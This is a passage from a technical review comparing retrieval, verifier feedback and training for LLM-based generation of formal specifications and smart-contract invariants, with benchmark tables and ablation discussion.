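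Even a perfectly flat relationship could arise because GPT-4 Turbo found the flaws using what it already knew. The retrieved property would then have added little, so the example's similarity would hardly matter. The CVE numbers date from 2018 to 2023, and OpenAI released this version of the model in January 2024, so descriptions of the flaws may well have been in its training data.

### Flaws with no counterpart in the knowledge base

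The access-control results offer some support for this explanation. PropertyGPT found three of the four flaws even though its knowledge base seems to lack access-control properties, and GPTScan+ found two of those three without using properties.

But a property can expose a missing access check without being about access control. For example, a function that lets anyone destroy anyone else's tokens would violate the ordinary token rule that a balance falls only if its owner made or approved the call. The success doesn't show whether the model adapted such a rule from the knowledge base or had already learned in training that functions like this need a check.

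PropertyGPT missed the two flaws for which even the researchers knew of no suitable property. One involved `delegatecall`, an instruction that makes a contract run another contract's code on its own stored data, which is dangerous if an attacker can choose the other contract. The other was predictable random numbers. A postcondition describes the state after a call, while unpredictability depends on what somebody could have worked out beforehand. More examples of the same kind would therefore not have helped. Slither, which searches code for known dangerous patterns, caught the `delegatecall` flaw, and GPTScan+ caught the predictable numbers.

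It would help to have the missing run with only the syntax sample in the prompt, and another with random properties from the same collection, as long as each function got the same number of candidates in every run. If the syntax sample alone led to about 26 finds, the model's own knowledge would explain the result. If random properties did as well as retrieved ones and both beat the syntax sample, the examples would be helping by showing the form of a property. Only a clear lead for the retrieved properties would show that their content carries over.

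Wahid and colleagues made the nearest existing comparison for smart contracts. They had three models write properties for contracts from Solady, a library of Solidity utilities, either with no examples or with two retrieved ones. Each example was another Solady contract with its human-written properties, and the retriever used the same embedding model as PropertyGPT. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the properties detect:

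| Model | Mutation score, no examples | Mutation score, two retrieved examples | Fully executable outputs, no examples | Fully executable outputs, two retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 18.8% | 42% | 48% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 15.6% | 8.4% | 25% | 32% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.5% | 8.9% | 18% | 32% |

With examples, all three models more often produced a set of properties that ran without errors, but for two of them, the properties caught only about half as many mutants. Wahid and colleagues suspect that the examples caused this drop, because the library is small and most of the retrieved contracts did something very different from the new one. A contract for handling dates can show how to lay out a test for a contract that manipulates bits, but not what to test.

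However, the averages are fragile because they leave out contracts for which a model produced nothing usable, and those contracts differ between conditions. On the LibBit contract, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 67% to zero when it was given examples, and Gemini's fell from 70% to zero. With roughly two dozen contracts in each average, LibBit alone could account for about three of the seven points that each model lost. The three models, all from 2024, did better when they first described the contract's functions and listed properties in English, without any examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 26.0% this way, compared with 31.7% for the human-written properties.

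### KBSPEC on a second benchmark

The results for KBSPEC, the Java system, are more encouraging. Wang and Sun built its knowledge base by practising on variants of the FormalBench test programs, which may have inflated its scores on that benchmark. To test whether the knowledge helped with other programs, they stopped adding entries and ran the system on SpecGenBench, a set of 120 other Java programs from SpecGen's developers.

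| Model | Benchmark | SpecGen pass rate | KBSPEC pass rate | Lead in points | Lead as a share of what SpecGen left unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | FormalBench | 41.6% | 74.0% | 32.3 | 55% |
| | SpecGenBench | 76.7% | 90.8% | 14.2 | 61% |
| GPT-5-mini | FormalBench | 28.2% | 47.4% | 19.2 | 27% |
| | SpecGenBench | 62.5% | 88.3% | 25.8 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | FormalBench | 47.9% | 62.7% | 14.7 | 28% |
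| | SpecGenBench | 77.5% | 85.0% | 7.5 | 33% |

KBSPEC's lead, in percentage points, shrank by more than half with GPT-5.2 and by about half with Claude Sonnet 5, but grew with GPT-5-mini. The decreases are hard to interpret because SpecGenBench is easier. SpecGen with GPT-5.2 already passes on 77% of the benchmark's programs, so no other system could lead it by more than 23 points.

The last column allows for this by giving KBSPEC's lead as a share of the programs that SpecGen left unverified. By that measure, the lead is larger on the new benchmark for all three models. The measure may overstate the transfer, though, because the programs left unverified in an easy set may need only small repairs. The numbers are also small. KBSPEC verified 17 more programs than SpecGen with GPT-5.2, 31 more with GPT-5-mini and 9 more with Claude Sonnet 5.

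On C@All, which also takes completeness into account, KBSPEC's lead for GPT-5.2 was steadier, at 11.9 points on FormalBench and 10.1 on SpecGenBench. The lead rose from 10.0 to 17.4 points for GPT-5-mini and fell from 8.7 to 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 5.

KBSPEC and SpecGen differ in procedure as well as in knowledge, so KBSPEC's lead over SpecGen doesn't prove that the benefit of the learned entries carried over. On FormalBench, with only the starting documents and no learned entries, KBSPEC's pass rate was 11 points below SpecGen's for GPT-5-mini and 20 points below for Claude Sonnet 5. Unless KBSPEC's procedure suits SpecGenBench much better than FormalBench, the learned entries must have contributed to the lead with those two models. With GPT-5.2, KBSPEC was ahead of SpecGen on FormalBench even without learned entries, so the procedure might explain its whole lead on SpecGenBench. Running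 KBSPEC without learned entries on SpecGenBench would show whether they contributed to the lead with each of the three models.

The new benchmark also bears on whether stored repairs lead a model to write weak specifications. About half of the repairs stored for GPT-5.2 relaxed a postcondition, and its average completeness on FormalBench was 12 points below SpecGen's. With the same repairs in its knowledge base, its completeness on SpecGenBench was less than two points below SpecGen's (79.7% against 81.2%). So GPT-5.2 seems to weaken specifications mainly on harder programs, where it may have no better way to get a proof.

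### Verifier habits and rules about purpose

KBSPEC probably carried over knowledge of the verifier. Between half and two thirds of its stored repairs deal with arithmetic limits, loops, or constructs that OpenJML doesn't fully support. For example, any method that adds up integers can overflow, so its precondition has to limit their size, whatever the numbers stand for.

The verifier's verdicts on SpecGenBench fit this explanation. With GPT-5-mini, SpecGen passed on 62.5% of the programs and failed on 3.3%. On the remaining third, the verifier timed out or stopped without a verdict. KBSPEC's passes and failures add up to 100% with every model. This could mean that KBSPEC learned which constructs to avoid, so the verifier always reached a verdict, but Wang and Sun may instead have counted timeouts and missing verdicts as failures.

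Both benchmarks use short standalone programs in the same language and the same verifier, so this is a mild test of transfer. It also barely covers rules that depend on a program's purpose, such as the limit on what a validator may withdraw. That limit comes from an agreement between people, whereas the specification of a method that finds the largest element follows from the code.

In earlier experiments on language tasks, retrieval also helped when the examples came from a different dataset, though less than when they came from the same one. Liu, Shen and colleagues, who varied the number of stored questions for GPT-3, also had the model classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, using three examples per prompt from another dataset, SST-2. Accuracy averaged 88.0% with random examples, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points over five runs, and was 92.0% with the most similar examples.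 Giving each review the label of its nearest neighbours, without GPT-3, did no better than guessing, so the model must have adapted the examples.

Their test on tables comes closer to the problem of unfamiliar code. GPT-3 had to describe a table from Wikipedia in a sentence, given two solved examples. Some test tables shared column headers with the stored ones and others shared none:

| Test tables | BLEU, random examples | BLEU, similar examples | Gain |
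|---|---|---|---|
| Headers also in the knowledge base | 31.2 | 47.8 | 16.6 |
| No shared headers | 25.6 | 32.9 | 7.3 |

Retrieval helped less than half as much when the table headers were new. When GPT-3 described a basketball player's statistics, the retrieved examples were sentences about other players' points, rebounds and assists per game, and it reported those three statistics for the new player. With random examples, it gave only the points and added a university that wasn't in the table. An example from the same field shows which facts are worth stating, much as a token specification shows which balances to compare. Examples from another field can still show the length and style of the sentence.

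*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) directly studies what carries over between programming tasks. A coding agent worked through six benchmarks, ranging from short puzzles to machine-learning research. For each benchmark, it could retrieve three notes from its work on the other five. With GPT-5-mini, the share of tasks solved within three attempts rose from 52.3% to 56.0%, or about 18 more tasks out of roughly 490. The gain was 2.6 percentage points with DeepSeek V3.2 and 1.8 with Qwen3-Coder.

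They then had GPT-5 classify how the notes helped on tasks the agent solved only with them. Strategies for algorithms accounted for 5.5% of the gains. Most of the rest came from working practices, such as reading the requirements before editing, keeping changes small, and writing a quick test when no official one exists. A model's account of why another model succeeded is weak evidence, but the scores are consistent with it. General lessons raised the average by 3.7 points, while complete records of earlier commands raised it by 1.1.

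The complete records did less well partly because the agent copied details that no longer applied. In one case, it reused a command from an earlier task that passed the option `sparse` to a library function, and the program crashed because the installed version didn't accept that option. In another, it carried a routine for writing files in the language R into a C++ project. A stored specification for an older version of a verifier could mislead a model in the same way.

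PropertyGPT stores complete properties rather than general lessons. This suits new code that closely resembles the old, such as another standard token. For code with a different purpose, the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that a note on how to state and prove a rule about balances might be more useful than the rule itself. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches for generating specifications.

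### Would generated invariants have stopped real thefts?

*Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues, August 2026) evaluates whether a tool can produce the exact check that would have stopped a theft, which is a stricter standard than finding a flaw. An invariant here is any condition that a contract tests while it runs, cancelling the transaction if the condition is false.

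The researchers started from a public collection of reconstructed attacks. For each attack, two of them worked independently for up to eight hours to write an invariant that would block it. They succeeded for 28 attacks, which together had cost about $1.07 billion, and failed for 25 others. The main result, that invariants blocked 28 out of 28 attacks, therefore covers only attacks for which the researchers had already found a working invariant.

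The researchers confirmed each invariant by replaying the real attack against the contract with the new check in place. They also replayed 108,637 earlier transactions to see whether the check would have disturbed normal use. The result was unchanged for 98.3% of them. Of the 1,526 that came out differently, some were earlier attacks or misuse, but the researchers classified about 970 as belonging to contracts whose invariants were too strict.

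Then they looked for the same 28 invariants in the output of three existing tools:

| Tool | Where it gets its invariants | Contracts with any output for the vulnerable function | Invariants that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvCon | Past transactions | 13 | 0 |
| InvCon+ | Past transactions, checked by a verifier | 24 | 0 |
| FLAMES | A language model fine-tuned on existing contracts | 28 | 2 |

FLAMES learned from invariants in more than 500,000 contracts, but even that many examples were not enough to produce the right rule in most cases. It learned to write invariants and produced some for every contract, but it usually missed the condition that mattered for that contract.

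Some of the 28 conditions should carry over easily. The `batchTransfer` function of the BeautyChain token sends the same sum $v$ to each of $n$ recipients, and the sender needs $n \times v$ tokens. The attacker chose $n = 2$ and $v = 2^{255}$. The product, $2^{256}$, is one more than the largest number the variable can hold, so it wrapped around to zero and the attacker needed no tokens at all. The invariant is

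$$v \le \frac{2^{256} - 1}{n}$$

and a programmer could write it without knowing what the token is for.

Other conditions depend on facts about the project. At Yearn, a service that invests its users' deposits, the attack went through a function named `earn`. The researchers' invariant lets only the project's governing account call it, which would have stopped the theft. But the replay showed that the invariant would also have blocked all 88 calls an automated account had made to `earn` in the ordinary running of the service. The researchers misjudged who was supposed to have access even though they had the source code and the published accounts of the attack, and a rule retrieved from another project is unlikely to have told them.

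The score of 2 out of 28 may understate how well the tools work. Bobadilla and colleagues counted an invariant only if it matched their own, so a different condition that would also have stopped the attack counted as a miss. They couldn't replay the attacks against the tools' invariants, because the tools don't specify precisely enough how to build those invariants into a contract. PropertyGPT's score of 17 out of 24 uses a more lenient standard, which counts a failed proof if it leads a person to the flaw. In BeautyChain, which appears in both studies, PropertyGPT found the flaw, but none of the other three tools produced the matching invariant.

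The two sets also contain different kinds of attack. Of the 28 invariants, eight concern prices and exchange rates, and three are locks against reentrancy. These eleven guard against attacks like those Liu and colleagues left out of their test, so PropertyGPT would probably do less well on the newer set.

It is unknown whether it would, because Bobadilla and colleagues did not test PropertyGPT. They discuss it among earlier work, but they could run only the three tools in the table from start to finish, and they remark that few projects had published usable replication packages. Liu and colleagues released their properties and raw results, but their industry partner is turning the prototype into a product, and they promised only a partly open version. They had faced the same obstacle with SmartInv, the system whose benchmark supplied the 24 attacks. Its developers had not shared their prepared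 versions of the faulty contracts or their raw results, so Liu and colleagues could compare the two systems only in words. The new benchmark of 28 attacks is available only on request.

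## Do stronger models and coding agents still need a knowledge base?

Most of the tests that compared prompts with and without examples used models from 2022 to 2024. Newer models may still need the examples, because formal languages remain rare in training data. General training also can't teach a model a private project's types or the rules its owners agreed on.

A coding agent may not need a separately prepared knowledge base. It can write a specification, run the verifier, read the errors and try again, so it may learn the notation as it goes. It can also search the project for specifications that people have already written and use those as its knowledge base.

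### SpecAgent and a general coding agent

Ma and colleagues compared SpecAgent with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (not its older model of the same name). The benchmark has 50 C programs from 14 open-source repositories, averaging 456 lines each, with human-written specifications for comparison. SpecAgent could look up examples in its knowledge base. Codex had no knowledge base, but it could edit the files and run Frama-C, the verifier for C.

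Precision and recall have the same meaning as in the SpecSyn study, with the verifier as judge:

| System | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecAgent | DeepSeek-V4 | 96.8% | 89.0% |
| SpecAgent | GPT-5 | 96.1% | 82.8% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 | 96.1% | 82.4% |
| Codex | DeepSeek-V4 | 91.7% | 82.4% |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 87.9% | 68.1% |
| SpecGen | DeepSeek-V4 | 95.2% | 74.5% |

SpecAgent's recall is 15 points higher than Codex's when both use GPT-5, a 2025 model, and 6.5 points higher when both use the newer DeepSeek-V4. This fits the idea that better models need less help. But the averages count each repository equally, and two of the 14 repositories, par and stb, account for nearly half of SpecAgent's lead over Codex with GPT-5.6.

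Another test measured how many of 811 given statements the generated specifications could prove. SpecAgent's specifications proved 604 and Codex's proved 523. The gap was small on the 269 statements about tiny programs with loops (81% against 77%) and wider on the other 542, which were about three larger projects (71% against 58%).

Codex made surprisingly little use of the verifier. With DeepSeek-V4, it ran Frama-C about twice per program, while SpecAgent ran it 26 times. The two took about the same time, and Codex cost 71 cents to SpecAgent's 62. Because Codex got so little feedback, the comparison is a weak test of what an agent can learn from it. Telling Codex to keep running the verifier might have narrowed the gap without any examples.

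### What the ablation leaves open

SpecAgent works in stages, and Ma and colleagues measured the effect of adding them one at a time:

| Stages | DeepSeek-V4: precision | DeepSeek-V4: recall | GPT-5: precision | GPT-5: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation with retrieval | 89.8% | 80.9% | 88.7% | 72.1% |
| With planning as well | 90.2% | 84.0% | 87.5% | 71.5% |
| With verification and repair as well | 94.8% | 82.1% | 94.3% | 76.2% |
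| Complete, with critique | 96.8% | 89.0% | 96.1% | 82.8% |

Even the simplest version retrieves examples, because SpecAgent looks them up as part of generation. No version ran without the knowledge base, so how much it contributed to the result is unknown.

Repair mainly raises precision, while the critique stage adds almost seven points of recall with either model. In the critique stage, a language model looks for weak specifications using a test that calls a function twice with the same input and has the verifier try to prove, from the specification alone, that the two results are equal. Suppose the specification of `max` requires only that no element exceed the result. For an array containing 3 and 9, both 9 and 10 would satisfy it, so the proof fails. Also requiring the result to be one of the elements fixes this. The test covers only return values, so it would not detect a weak statement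 about what a function writes to memory.

With DeepSeek-V4, SpecAgent's recall before the critique stage is 82.1%, about the same as the 82.4% that Codex reached without a knowledge base, so SpecAgent leads in recall only after the critique. With GPT-5, it is already eight points ahead of Codex before the critique. The examples may have helped GPT-5 more because it is the older model, though planning and repair could also explain the difference. Running SpecAgent without its retrieval tool would separate the effect of the examples from that of planning and repair.

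Feedback also stopped improving SpecAgent's results after six runs per program. The share of programs whose specifications fully passed the verifier rose from 36% with two runs to 62% with six, then stayed between 60% and 64% with more runs.

### Examples for reasoning models

Examples can distract reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested five such models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Adding worked solutions that included the reasoning lowered every model's accuracy on both tests, and adding more of them lowered it further. Specifications may distract these models less, because they are much shorter than the worked solutions and show a notation instead of a way of thinking.

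Examples can also make larger models less accurate. In a classification task, *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) found that examples lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 58.3% to 55.9%. When the researchers left the examples in the prompt but prevented the model from using them for its final answer, accuracy rose to 59.3%. The drop therefore seems to come from the content of the examples, not the length of the prompt. The differences are small, and the researchers tested this on only one model, in a compressed version.

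Correct examples can still lower a model's performance. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) kept the answers correct but changed how the example questions were expressed, so that they no longer resembled the new question. Performance often fell substantially, particularly for smaller models and harder tasks. In specification work, a correct rule from a project with very different code could have the same effect.

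Examples make little difference to a strong model on a familiar task. According to *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples typically improved GPT-5.2's text classification scores by 1 to 3%, while the small model Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%. GPT-5.2 had less room to improve, since it already scored 95 out of 100 on one of the tests.

Examples can still help stronger models when the task is new to them. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) used an invented network of fruit names, in which the model had to find the word two steps to the right. GPT-6.1-Terra, the newest model in any of these tests, exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 examples, and all three commercial models in the experiment improved substantially. But the prompts forbade written reasoning, and the models might have needed fewer examples if they had been allowed to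 use it.

These results suggest that examples help most when they supply something the model doesn't know. A strong model may already know the grammar of Dafny or JML, and KBSPEC's learned entries helped GPT-5.2 less than they helped GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 5. A model is less likely to know a project's own conventions, which are closer to the invented network. No study of specifications seems to have tested this on a model of the GPT-6 generation.

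### Verifier feedback and library search

Agents that write proofs in Lean allow a more direct comparison of feedback and retrieval. They prove given theorems instead of writing specifications, and they mostly look up lemmas from Mathlib, Lean's large mathematics library.

In *AutoformBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved between 36 and 45 problems when they could run Lean in some form. Without any feedback from Lean, they solved 4 and 1, respectively. Removing a special search engine for Mathlib mattered much less, but the agents could still access the library's contents by searching its files.

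*LeanCat* (2025) tested Gemini 3 Pro with and without search on problems in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. In both cases, the model could correct its proofs after reading Lean's errors. With search, its success rate on the medium problems rose from 7.5% to 17.5%, and it solved some of the hard problems, none of which it had solved without search. On the easy problems, feedback alone raised the success rate from 30% to 45%. An agent can learn from an error message that a lemma's name is wrong, but this is a slow way to find the lemma it needs.

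In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), search improved results less than feedback and a memory of earlier attempts did. *CP-Agent* (2026) also reports a smaller gain from retrieval than from feedback, in competitive programming. On one benchmark, checking and revising programs raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate from 25.8% to 46.1%. Adding retrieval of past repairs raised it to 48.5% and cut the cost per problem from 4.3 to 3.5 cents, because the agent wasted fewer attempts.

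Feedback helps an agent less with writing specifications than with writing proofs. A proof of a given theorem is finished once Lean accepts it, but a verifier also accepts specifications that are too weak to be useful. An example of a strong specification, or a test like SpecAgent's, might therefore still help after the agent has mastered the notation.

### Training instead of retrieval

Developers can also train a model on specifications so that it needs no examples in the prompt. *FLAMES* (Eshghie, Morello and colleagues, 2025), which produced only 2 of the 28 invariants in the study of real thefts, works this way. The researchers collected Solidity files from deployed contracts and removed near-copies, which made up more than 96% of the files, leaving 514,506. They trained one version of CodeLlama 7B on 20,000 of these and another on 100,000. In each training file, they hid the condition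 inside one `require` statement, Solidity's usual form of runtime check, and the model learned to fill it in.

They tested the models on 5,000 hidden conditions and on 108 vulnerable contracts with working attacks. An attack counts as blocked only if the contract still passes its ordinary tests, and the table gives the result for the best placement of the new conditions:

| Model | Same as or equivalent to the human condition | Attacks blocked |
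|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B without this training | 23.5% | 16 of 108 |
| Trained on 20,000 files | 33.8% | 22 of 108 |
| Trained on 100,000 files | 44.5% | 22 of 108 |

Five times as much data made the output much more like what programmers write but did not increase the number of blocked attacks. The results in the first column may be inflated, because the filter could miss near-copies of training files in the test set. The test files were separate from the training files, but Eshghie and colleagues detected near-copies by comparing the words in two files, so a copy with renamed variables could go undetected.

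FLAMES learns from conditions that people have written. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains models without them, using reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. The models receive a programming problem in English, limits on the input and some test cases, and write a specification in Lean.

Scoring a specification automatically is hard because a computer may not be able to run it. For example, a natural specification for deciding whether $n$ is a perfect square is that some whole number $k$ satisfies $k^2 = n$, but a computer can't try every $k$. The model therefore also writes an executable version, such as one that tries each $k$ from 0 to $n$, and a separate theorem states that the two versions always agree. The system runs the executable version on right and wrong answers, and rewards the model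 if that version accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. Language models also check for faults that the tests miss, such as a specification that merely repeats an algorithm.

These are the shares of problems with an accepted specification on the first attempt. The first benchmark is the researchers' own set of 300 problems, and the second is Verina, a separate set of 189:

| Model | AUXSPEC-Test | Verina, with test cases in the prompt |
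|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B without this training | 4.5% | 28.8% |
| After imitating accepted answers | 18.7% | 57.3% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 65.7% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.8% | 85.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.7% | 86.2% |

An open model with 27 billion parameters thus overtook the strongest commercial models in the comparison. Most of its gain on the first benchmark came from feedback rather than from imitating examples, although imitation gave the model its starting point. GPT-5.6 Sol does much better on Verina than on AUXSPEC-Test, so the unusual format of AUXSPEC-Test probably causes many of its failures there. A model might learn that format from retrieved examples without any training, but none of the baselines used such examples.

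The scores somewhat overstate quality. When the researchers examined 100 accepted specifications by hand, they found errors in ten, all in the part that defines a valid input.

Training and retrieval differ greatly in the material they require and in how they take in something new:

| System | Material | When a new specification arrives |
|---|---|---|
| PropertyGPT | 623 properties written by experts | Add an entry |
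| SpecAgent | 184 annotated functions | Add an entry |
| FLAMES | 20,000 or 100,000 contract files | Train again |
| AUXSPEC | 19,492 worked samples, then 13,637 tasks with tests | Train again |

AUXSPEC doesn't need expert-written specifications to start with, because a larger model, Kimi-K3, wrote the first 3,037. But it needs problems with test cases and reliable solutions, which are plentiful for programming contests and scarce for smart contracts. For example, developers of a new lending protocol must decide what it should do before they can easily list correct and incorrect outcomes.

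Retraining can also damage other skills. In the AUXSPEC experiments, imitation lowered the models' scores on all four general tests of mathematics, science and programming, and reinforcement learning recovered about half or more of each loss. A knowledge base leaves the model unchanged, and a maintainer who finds a wrong specification can delete it. Retraining and retrieval can also work together. After training on files from the same project, Rango still proved many more theorems with retrieval than without it.

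### Agents that build their own collections

An agent can also save its own verified work for later. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify 37 published algorithms, mostly about graphs. The agent drafts the preconditions and postconditions, and after a person approves them, the agent can't change them without permission. It then writes the loop invariants and the proof.

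The agent first tests its invariants by running a Python version of the program, so it can find weak ones without a retrieved example. In the earlier loop that adds 2 to `num` `t` times, one candidate invariant is that the total never exceeds `num + 2t`. This is true in every real run. The tool then sets the total to `num + 2t` at the start of the first pass. The candidate still holds, but one more pass breaks it, so it can't support a proof on its own.

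The stored knowledge consists of shared libraries of definitions and proved lemmas, plus lesson files and a catalogue that record which approaches worked and which failed. The most effective recorded technique hides definitions from the verifier until a lemma needs them. On the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, it eliminated 36 timeouts and reduced the verifier's work by 93%. The agent later used the same technique on algorithms from a different field.

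These figures measure the technique, not the benefit of storing it in a knowledge base. Wesselink and colleagues didn't run a comparison without the libraries or lesson files, and they say their evaluation doesn't isolate any component. Several early proofs stalled for weeks, and progress resumed when the researchers added tools for diagnosing slow proofs. The algorithms are also well known, so Claude had probably seen many of them in training, and for one, the agent could draw on a detailed published proof in another proof assistant.

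*VeriBase* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did measure this, though for code and proofs in Lean, with the specification given in advance. The system solves a set of tasks and turns the solutions into a library. For example, it extracts the sorting step from a program that sorts numbers by their last digit, then rewrites the step and its theorems to cover sorting by any chosen feature. It then merges overlapping entries from different tasks. Building a general library from 4,191 tasks cost about $431.

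This library raised the average success rate across three benchmarks and three models from 2026 from 63.0% to 73.0%. Adding a second library, built from tasks like those in each benchmark, raised it to 78.5%. The agents could run Lean and correct their work in every condition, so stored knowledge helped even when feedback was available. At most 207 of the 661 successful solutions mention the library explicitly, but this count misses some indirect uses.

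Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of tasks used to build the library. On Verina, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 66.7% of the problems with no library and 80.2% with the full one. Libraries built from 100 and 500 tasks gave results between these, with diminishing returns. The 500-task library saved almost as much time as the full one. For the other two benchmarks, they removed test problems that shared an identifier with a library task, but they don't mention doing so for Verina.

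How the system processed the solutions mattered more than how many entries it kept. GLM 5.2 attempted 100 tasks from the benchmark VeriContest with different collections to search:

| Collection | Definitions and theorems | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69 |
| Original solutions | 37,603 | 72 |
| Generalised but not merged | 17,145 | 65 |
| Merged but not generalised | 9,964 | 71 |
| Generalised and merged | 5,940 | 85 |

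The smallest collection did best by a wide margin. The original solutions, which most resemble the entries in PropertyGPT's knowledge base, led to only three more solved tasks, which could easily be chance.
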